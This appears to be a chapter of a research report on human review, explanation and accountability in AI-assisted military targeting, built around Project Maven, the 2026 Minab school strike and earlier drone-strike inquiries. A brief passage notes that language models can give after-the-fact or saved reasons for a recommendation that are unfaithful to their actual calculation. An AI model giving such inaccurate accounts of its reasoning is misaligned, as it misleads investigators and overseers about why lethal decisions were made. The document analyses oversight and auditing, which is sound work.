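Even on the first day of the war, 20 reviewers could have given each target nearly ten minutes. At the rate Maven can reportedly process targets, they would have had less than two. These figures assume that reviewers take no breaks and that only one person reviews each target. If a lawyer and an intelligence analyst both have to review it, the time halves. No public account gives the actual number of reviewers. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant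 secretary of state, thinks the reviewers had very little time.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders want to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* converts this to one decision every 3.6 seconds. Split among a targeting cell of 20 people, that rate gives each person 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to dismiss an obvious mistake, but it seems too short to weigh the danger to a neighbouring apartment block.

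Preparing targets in advance doesn't guarantee a slow review either, because a target can stay on the list for weeks after someone has thought about it for only a few minutes. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in an interview that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That is a change from between nine and 18 days of one person's time per target in 2003 to about five minutes in 2026, if the planner worked 12 hours every day. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and others may have reviewed the targets afterwards.

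Reviewers can run short of time because there are too many targets for the staff available, or because a target will move before they finish. Suppose that 800 of a day's 1,000 targets are bunkers and depots that planners have already studied, and that checking each one for changes takes two minutes. That uses 1,600 of the 9,600 minutes available and leaves 40 minutes for each of the other 200 targets. If those are mobile launchers that drive away after 15 minutes, reviewers can't use all 40. More staff would help with the first kind of shortage but wouldn't give reviewers any longer before a launcher moves.

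The two-minute check can miss that a depot has changed use since planners studied it. Old intelligence reportedly contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. For prepared targets, the most useful part of an explanation may be the date of the newest evidence.

With 5,000 proposals a day, each of 20 reviewers sees 250 and has under two minutes to check each one. If 98% of the proposals are right, which would be very good, each reviewer still receives about five wrong ones per shift, scattered among 245 right ones. The whole group receives 100 wrong proposals a day.

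If the reviewers spent ten minutes on each target, they would get through only 960 of the 5,000. The software's ranking would in practice determine which 4,040 nobody looked at. *War on the Rocks* calls a related problem the "triage trap", in which a program determines which options a commander sees. Explaining how the program ranks targets could then matter more than explaining each target near the top.

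### The case for speed

Armed forces wanted to decide faster long before they had AI. In 2000 John Jumper, the head of the US Air Force's combat command, set a goal of destroying newly discovered targets within "single-digit minutes". Speed matters because some targets, such as mobile missile launchers, can soon move. If the staff spend half an hour studying a good explanation, the launcher may fire and leave, and its missile may kill people whom a faster strike could have saved.

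Speed can also save lives in tasks that don't involve killing anyone. In the Washington Institute's analysis, the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a general who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers 125 miles in 25 minutes, so it could pass the danger before the warning arrived. A false warning usually leads only to a detour, so pilots can act on a warning before asking for the reason behind it.

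During a large missile attack, people may have to let the machine fire without approving each shot. If 12 missiles arrive within a minute, a single operator approving every shot has about five seconds for each. Despite the Patriot's record, Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. In these attacks, an operator who trusts the system too little can be as dangerous as one who trusts it too much.

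Faster software could give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On an eight-hour shift, that left about 14 minutes for analysis. A program that did half of the collecting would free nearly four hours. Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 war. A commander could use the time saved to examine each target more closely, or to strike many more targets with the same staff.

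Supporters also hope that AI will make strikes more precise and so protect civilians. There is little evidence for this. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early use of the programme in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm, though this finding may not apply to the current version.

The need for review also depends on where the fighting is. Manson reports that American planners expect to accept more risk from algorithms in a war over Taiwan than in urban fighting, because civilian ships would have had time to leave the area and anything still there would more likely be hostile. The argument is reasonable as long as the ships have left and the software can recognise the force's own vessels.

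### Explaining limits before the mission

When a crew will have only seconds to decide, the obvious remedy is to explain the system's limits in advance. For a Patriot crew, this might mean an hour of instruction on how a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder can look like an incoming missile, followed by practice with examples of both. Lacey (2026) argues more broadly in *Humanity's Last Order* that if AI pushes war beyond the speed of human thought, success will depend on military education and on how well commanders have expressed their intent beforehand.

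Teaching users a system's limits takes a lot of time, and the training goes out of date. Developers worked on Maven in 90-day cycles with the Army corps that tested it, so a briefing on its weaknesses might need revision four times a year. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy, which aims to put new models in service within 30 days of release, would make it harder to keep training current. Limits can also change without an update. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and then worked with its developers to improve it. They had to know its normal performance well to notice the decline.

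Explaining a system's limits in advance can't prepare crews for every situation. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews how to question the system's classifications and added cases like the two shootdowns to their training. Hawley reports that crews still made similar errors in later tests, particularly when events didn't go as scripted. Advance explanation is still the most promising remedy for decisions made in seconds, mainly because other remedies need time that the crew doesn't have.

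### Explaining only the unusual cases

When decisions must be made in minutes, software could explain only the cases that look unusual. DARPA's programme found explanations particularly valuable in such cases. Suppose a program marks 5% of 5,000 proposals as unusual, and one of the 20 reviewers spends 20 minutes on each of those 250. That takes 5,000 of the reviewers' combined 9,600 minutes, leaving just under a minute for each of the other 4,750 proposals.

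The division works only if most of the mistakes are among the unusual cases. The Tornado would probably not have been marked as unusual, because it met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile. A program that has only old images might also fail to mark a school in a former barracks. If 60 of the 100 wrong proposals are marked, the other 40 get less than a minute each, and reviewers may look at them less carefully because they assume that unmarked proposals are routine.

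Staff could measure this problem by fully reviewing a random sample of the ordinary cases. A 1% sample would be about 48 proposals. At 20 minutes each, they would take 960 minutes to review, or two reviewers' whole shifts. The reviewers would catch hardly any of that day's 40 mistakes, but over several weeks they would learn how many mistakes the program was passing as routine. A commander could then tighten the filter or stop using it.

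### A second AI that argues against the recommendation

The article in *War on the Rocks* proposes using AI as a "live red team" to test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while staff are considering it. For example, a second program could search for signs that a building is a clinic, or flag that a strike would offend an ally. It could search thousands of documents much faster than a human reviewer.

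Suppose such a program objects to 80 of the 100 wrong proposals and mistakenly objects to 10% of the 4,900 right ones. Reviewers would get 80 + 490 = 570 objections. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 12 people, so a group of 20 could manage it. But only 14% of the objections would be correct, and reviewers who noticed that most were wrong might start dismissing them as quickly as the targeter accepted targets. The program would also miss 20 wrong proposals, and reviewers might take the lack of an objection as approval.

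Those numbers hold only if the second program can find mistakes that the first one missed. If both use the same outdated map, they will probably agree about the school. A second program with different data would be more useful than one that writes more persuasive objections from the same data. A person should also be able to check its objection, such as "The newest image is from 2019; a later map shows a playground." The article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time that the machine saved. This remedy is worth testing, but it is still a proposal, with no results from combat.

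### Forced delays

A rule that makes people wait before firing might well have saved the Tornado. A delay helps when new evidence is likely to arrive during it, as when an aircraft changes course or a drone gets a clearer view. How the delay ends also matters. In the F-18 case, the standby rule gave the officer a chance to look again, but an order that sounded like preparation ended the delay and triggered a missile launch.

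A required delay before each strike doesn't give busy reviewers more time per proposal. If 5,000 proposals arrive each day and each must wait ten minutes, the first strike happens ten minutes later, but proposals keep arriving at the same rate. Twenty reviewers still have 1.9 minutes for each. A delay helps only if it is long enough for some proposals to lapse, and the first to lapse are those for mobile targets, which may be the most urgent.

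Requiring permission to fire can make a missile defence system ineffective. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight, so the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Hawley remarks that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

*War on the Rocks* gives a harder example. Intelligence has found an enemy commander responsible for many deaths, in a compound where a strike would be lawful. The commander is about to leave for an unknown place, so officials may lose the target if they wait. But the commander is also in secret talks about a ceasefire, which the strike would almost certainly end. An explanation of how software identified the commander would not help officials decide whether to strike. They could prepare by agreeing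 beforehand which people and places need a political decision, however little time there is.

### Fewer targets

Reviewers would have more time for each target if commanders considered fewer of them. The pace reported after three weeks of the Iran war was 300 to 500 targets a day, which would give 20 reviewers between 19 and 32 minutes for each. That is enough time to read a layered explanation and ask for a newer image. Commanders could also set a daily limit based on how long a careful review takes. If it takes ten minutes and 20 people are available, the limit is 960 targets a day, even if the software can propose more.

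The usual objection is that every target left out is an enemy capability left intact. This loss is serious on the first day of a war, when surprise may allow a force to destroy missiles before anyone can launch them, but it may be smaller later. O'Connor writes that by July 2026 Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still striking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This suggests that the last few thousand targets were worth less than the first, and that reviewing them more slowly would have sacrificed little. The strikes may still have been useful, since Iran might have been able to do more without them.

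A force can limit targets in this way only when it controls the pace. The United States could have struck 300 targets in Iran on a given day instead of 500, but a crew defending a city against missiles can't decide how many the enemy will fire.

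## Explaining a decision afterwards

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the British Tornado, while the board of inquiry could spend months studying the decision. Even after a strike, an explanation can help investigators find the error, determine who was responsible and correct the system before the next strike.

Investigating a mistake, assigning blame and fixing the program require different information. Suppose the program that flags trucks as missile launchers recommends firing, a crew fires, and the truck turns out to have been carrying flour. An investigator can rerun the program without the radio signal, see the recommendation disappear, and conclude that the program relied too much on that signal. Whether the commander is to blame depends on other facts, such as whether anyone had warned that aid workers use the same radio. Engineers can't safely change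 the program on the evidence of one truck. They have to test the new version on many others, since a program that ignores the radio signal may miss real launchers.

Investigators are also at a disadvantage because they know the outcome. Someone who knows that a building was a school will spot the playground in a satellite image at once, but an analyst who expected a naval base might have seen a parade ground. To judge the analyst fairly, a review could show the image to ten other analysts, among images of real bases. If nine of them notice the playground, the first analyst was probably careless, but if only two do, the way the force checks images is a bigger problem than the analyst.

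### What investigators need on record

An investigator first has to know that AI was involved. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, helicopters attacked a vehicle carrying three men home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Shabibi reports that Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, long after the military had rejected Barakat's claim. The detection was correct, since there was a vehicle. If the men were farm workers, the mistake was to treat them as a threat, but nobody outside the military could ask how the detection had affected that judgment.

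Beyond that, an investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each input, its source and when someone observed it | Whether the program worked from old, copied or false information |
| The version of each model, with its settings and thresholds | Whether the same program gives the same result again |
| The full output, with scores and rejected alternatives | How close the program came to a different result |
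| Everything on the operator's screen, including warnings | What the operator could have known |
| What the operator opened, changed, rejected and approved, with times | Whether anyone checked the result |

An input can have several dates. A database entry may be based on a photograph from one year, written up in another and reviewed in a third. If the screen shows only the review date, an old photograph can look new.

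As with the chain of four programs, rerunning a decision requires a working copy of each model, not just its version number. Language models need extra care because they can answer the same question differently each time. If an investigator reruns one 100 times and gets a recommendation to strike 60 times, the original recommendation was partly a matter of chance.

Storage limits rarely justify keeping only the labels. Drone video at five megabits a second takes up about 54 gigabytes a day, which fits on a cheap memory card. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log, so it would have to transmit the important parts before impact, and jamming may prevent that.

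### Why a reason written later is weaker evidence

An investigator might ask an AI planning assistant in June why it recommended a strike in March. Unless someone saved a record of the original calculation, the assistant has no trace of it and writes a plausible explanation from the question and whatever documents the investigator supplies. If those documents mention that the target was a school, the explanation may attribute the recommendation to old imagery, whether or not the imagery affected it. The company may also have replaced the model since March, in which case the investigator is questioning a different program.

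A reason saved in March is better evidence, mainly of what the operator knew. An operator who read "two independent sources" had better grounds for approving the strike than one who read "one source, from 2016". The saved reason may still be unfaithful, as the tests on language models showed. To find the cause, the investigator should rerun the saved version of the program on the saved inputs, changing them one at a time. Although the rerun also happens later, it tests what the program does instead of relying on the program's account of itself.

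Human testimony has a similar weakness. A witness who has since learned that children died may sincerely remember doubts they didn't have at the time. Radio recordings and chat messages from the operation are more reliable, although people don't say or write everything they think.

### How reviewers reconstruct human reasoning

On August 29, 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the attack and presented his findings that November.

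Said's team interviewed the people involved and compared their accounts with the video to establish what they knew at each point. The watchers had intelligence that the Islamic State was planning an attack and would use a white Corolla. They followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours, and everything he did seemed to fit that intelligence. When men loaded containers into the car, the watchers thought they were loading explosives, but the containers probably held water. Said attributed the mistake to poor communication and to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video also showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time.

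The review found no violation of the law of war, and nobody was punished, but Said recommended that someone in the strike cell have the job of challenging the group's assumptions. An explanation can correct a system made up of people in this way. If he had found only that the watchers misidentified some containers, the natural remedy would have been a better camera.

As with Petrov's decision, nobody could rerun the eight hours without the tip about a white Corolla, so Said had to infer the tip's influence from what people said and did. Security-camera footage obtained by New York Times reporters, not the military's own records, first exposed the error. It showed Ahmadi and his colleagues filling containers with water. Commanders had defended the strike until then.

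An earlier inquiry shows why investigators need the original video as well as the notes people made while watching it. On April 1, 2018, an American drone attacked a pickup in Somalia and killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), a task force had watched live footage and noted each time an "adult male" got in or out. It had mistaken the woman and child for one man, so anyone who read only the log would have been misled about who was in the pickup. The inquiry acknowledged the two deaths but concluded that the task force had followed standard procedures. That finding is relevant to discipline, but if the procedures allowed this mistake, following them again could repeat it.

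### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

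The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The American target database still listed the site as military. A preliminary inquiry found that officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which relies on a New York Times report from March 11.

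An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

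The imagery behind the target was reportedly seven years old, but its age doesn't fully explain the mistake. Satellite images from 2016 already showed a fence and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. If both reports are right, an image from 2019 would have been enough to show that the site had changed, but nobody had used it to correct the older military label.

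The commanders may also have had a warning. According to CNN's sources, cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), the Pentagon's software for developing targets marks entries that need rechecking, and senior officers set these marks aside to save time. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first, and many fixed sites were still unchecked when the war began.

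Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry gave Bloomberg a somewhat different account in September. They said that intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Both accounts come from anonymous officials. Both could be true if commanders saw so many warnings that one more made no difference, or if some reviewers never saw the warning. A record of what each reviewer saw on screen would settle this.

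Reviewers who all rely on the same database entry are likely to miss the same errors. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, only about 3% of errors would get past all five. But if they only confirm that the database lists a naval base, almost every error in the database will get past them.

### Whether people or AI were to blame

In March, unnamed officials said that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike and suggested human error, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*. In November, former officials took a similar view of the wider war, O'Connor reports. They said the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing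 to verify its intelligence.

The Pentagon's inquiry reportedly gives AI a larger role. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, another summary of Bloomberg's findings, reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

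Palantir could be right about the software and the inquiry right about its users. If nobody designed Maven to check whether entries were current, the missing check wasn't a malfunction. But the staff who expected it misunderstood the system, and may have checked less carefully themselves. Asking whether people or AI were to blame leaves out this misunderstanding, which someone could have corrected before the war.

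Other decisions did not involve software. The end of diplomatic talks left planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site. Even a team of ten could not have studied 1,000 targets closely, but it might have started with those next to schools.

Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would rule it out. A source told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. If so, explanations have begun to help correct the system, though nobody has published how many errors the tools miss.

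### What the Pentagon has not disclosed

The Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site, an official told Associated Press (2026). Within a week, the first two stages of the usual damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One official said that an independent inquiry had replaced this stage, but CNN's sources said that both could have happened at the same time.

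The general in charge of that inquiry submitted a report in April. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July a defence official said it was still going on, and an official attributed the delay to the number of failures and how many years they went back. Some two dozen Democratic senators complained that Congress had not received the findings. Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one since.

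Secrecy may also have kept the lessons from people who needed them. According to Cohen, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Protecting sources can be a good reason to keep such material from the public, but it's harder to see why a force would keep a warning about its own target database from the people using it.

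The public doesn't know several facts that matter for explanation, including who saw the warnings, what Maven displayed about the site, how high it ranked the site, and whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public account establishes whether the school was one of them. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask about AI in targeting.

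The missing facts also affect legal responsibility. Human Rights Watch argues that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch notes that a serious violation is a war crime if someone acted deliberately or recklessly, so a commander who saw that the entry was years old and approved the strike to save time is in a different legal position from one who saw no warning. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict also demands reforms to prevent the next failure. Those reforms require finding out why the entry stayed wrong for so long, even if a prosecution might need to establish only what one officer knew.

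### Which explanation could have exposed the error

Most of the usual explanations of a model's output would have been little help in Minab. Suppose a program ranked the school as a target and explained, "This site ranks high because it belongs to a Revolutionary Guard naval base." That could have been a faithful account of the program's calculation, even though the database entry it relied on was false. Feature attribution would have attributed most of the score to the same entry. A counterfactual, "The site would not be on the list if the database did not classify it as military," would have been slightly better, because it identifies the fact a reviewer most needs to check.

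The most useful explanation would have described the provenance of that fact:

> The military classification predates the wall around this building. An analyst reported changes to the site in 2019. Nobody has resolved that report.

A reviewer could read this in under ten seconds and would know what to look for in the next image. But the analyst's note was in a separate tool, so before any program could have produced this, someone would have had to connect the databases, which has little to do with AI.

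If CNN's sources are right, commanders did have a simpler kind of provenance, a mark on old entries, and went ahead anyway. Such a mark is easy to dismiss when most entries have it. If 600 of 1,000 targets are marked and each takes 20 minutes to check, the work takes 200 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 25 people. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably find 25 people, even on the eve of a war. If it can't, it could check the marked sites in towns first and leave the other marked sites off the target list until someone has checked them.

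Another remedy is to compare the database with information from outside the military. Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* found archived copies of the school's official website. Some targeting experts suggest automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps. These checks would also raise false alarms, and an enemy could list a barracks online as a school. A person should therefore review any target with a mismatch, and can ask for a new image.

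Correcting the staff's false idea of Maven required another explanation, about the system as a whole: "Maven does not check whether database entries are out of date." If that was true, hearing this one sentence in training might have prompted staff to check for themselves. Wood's emphasis on trained teams fits this part of the case well, because a crew that had practised with deliberately outdated entries would have learned that Maven did not catch them. But the crew would still have needed information about this particular building to know that its entry was outdated.

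### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, so it can't establish whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Shabibi's analysis for Airwars and The Intercept covers a longer period. It examines civilian harm from American operations in Somalia around December 2017, when Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase. Developers had first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived.

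This before-and-after comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed too. The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and the 2018 strike on the pickup took place under those rules. A count of deaths after December 2017 would include Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter whether or not Maven played any part in the strike.

The number of strikes matters as well. In a hypothetical example, a force carries out ten strikes and kills five civilians in the year before it gets AI, then carries out 40 strikes and kills 16 civilians the following year. Civilian deaths have more than tripled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. Supporters could say that each strike had become safer, and critics could reply that the software made the extra 30 strikes possible. Both could be right, so a good study should report both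 total deaths and deaths per strike.

The military also keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted. If it assisted only a quarter of the later strikes, the total depends more on the other three quarters. With a full list, researchers could compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to account for the fact that commanders may have used Maven for harder cases.

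The study is therefore weak evidence that Maven harmed civilians in Somalia. It is more useful as a reply to people who claim that AI has already made strikes more precise, since the military hasn't released the data that could support that claim.

### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, calls for human judgment and explainable technology. It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapon technologies and data sources must be open to audit, and the operator's screen must give transparent feedback on the system's status. But the screen could correctly show that a weapon is working, has a target and is ready to fire without showing why the weapon selected that target.

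The directive probably would not have helped in Minab, because a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates chosen by people isn't an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, and Maven isn't usually considered a weapon. A database entry needed explaining more than any other part of the process. In June 2026 the White House ordered an overdue revision of the directive. The revision could cover decision-support systems, but the administration also wants faster adoption of AI, so it might loosen the requirements instead.

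The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on June 10, 2026, would put some of these requirements into law. It would require systems to allow human supervision and intervention and to keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee otherwise largely supports autonomous weapons and wants the department to use them as much as it can.

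The record requirement is the most relevant to explanation, and it is clearest about data. Read strictly, it would require the force to keep the outdated entry, its date and the image behind it. "Logic" is harder to define for a learned model. A company could hand over millions of weights, a heatmap or a paragraph that a language model wrote afterwards, and claim that any of these was a record of the logic. A more useful requirement would be to keep enough information for an independent investigator to rerun the decision and change the inputs.

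The repository could also miss cases like Minab, because officials might not classify the strike as a system failure if Palantir is right that Maven worked as designed. Reports of near misses may be the most valuable part of the repository, because they reveal weaknesses before anyone dies. If an analyst had caught a clinic with an old military label the week before the strike, a report could have led others to look for similar entries. As airlines have long recognised, people will report such cases only if they don't expect to be punished for them.

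A committee draft doesn't bind the Pentagon. Both chambers of Congress have to agree on a final text and the president has to sign it, and provisions can change or disappear before then. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

### The Red Cross position

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a legally binding international ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, where and how long the weapons operate, and the situations in which forces use them. It also recommends human supervision and the ability to switch the weapons off.

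The position requires both explanation and predictability, whereas Wood would put much more weight on predictability. The explanation the position requires is of the weapon's effects, which is not quite the same as an explanation of its calculations. A commander could perhaps meet this standard for a mine-hunting drone by knowing what triggers its weapon, how large the explosion is and where the drone can travel, without understanding every layer of its network.

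The proposed bans apply to weapons and would not cover most decision-support software. The Red Cross argues that such software should support human judgment and not replace it. This is a sensible principle, but in Minab people did make the final judgment. Whether the software supported them or replaced part of their work depends on how much of the checking they had left to it.

### Whether human approval can be audited

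Oliverio reports that at the congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, critics of relying on a final human approval also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. The Pentagon's standing answer, which Admiral Cooper gave in March, is that humans make the final decisions.

The Pentagon's answer may be true and still not address the objection. No public evidence suggests that software alone decided to attack the school. Several people reportedly reviewed the target, and each approval would have satisfied a rule that a human must decide. But an approval log could list all their names without showing whether any of them had a realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

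Auditors could check whether reviewers really assess each target by recording how long they spend on it, which evidence they open and how often they reject a proposal. A thousand approvals without a rejection might mean that the list was excellent or that nobody was really checking. Auditors could find out which by hiding 20 false targets in an exercise, such as schools with an outdated military label. If reviewers reject 18 of them, their approval is a real safeguard, but if they reject only two, it offers little protection. The exercise would have to run at the speed of the first day of a war, because reviewers who catch 18 when they have 20 minutes for each target may catch far fewer when they have two minutes.
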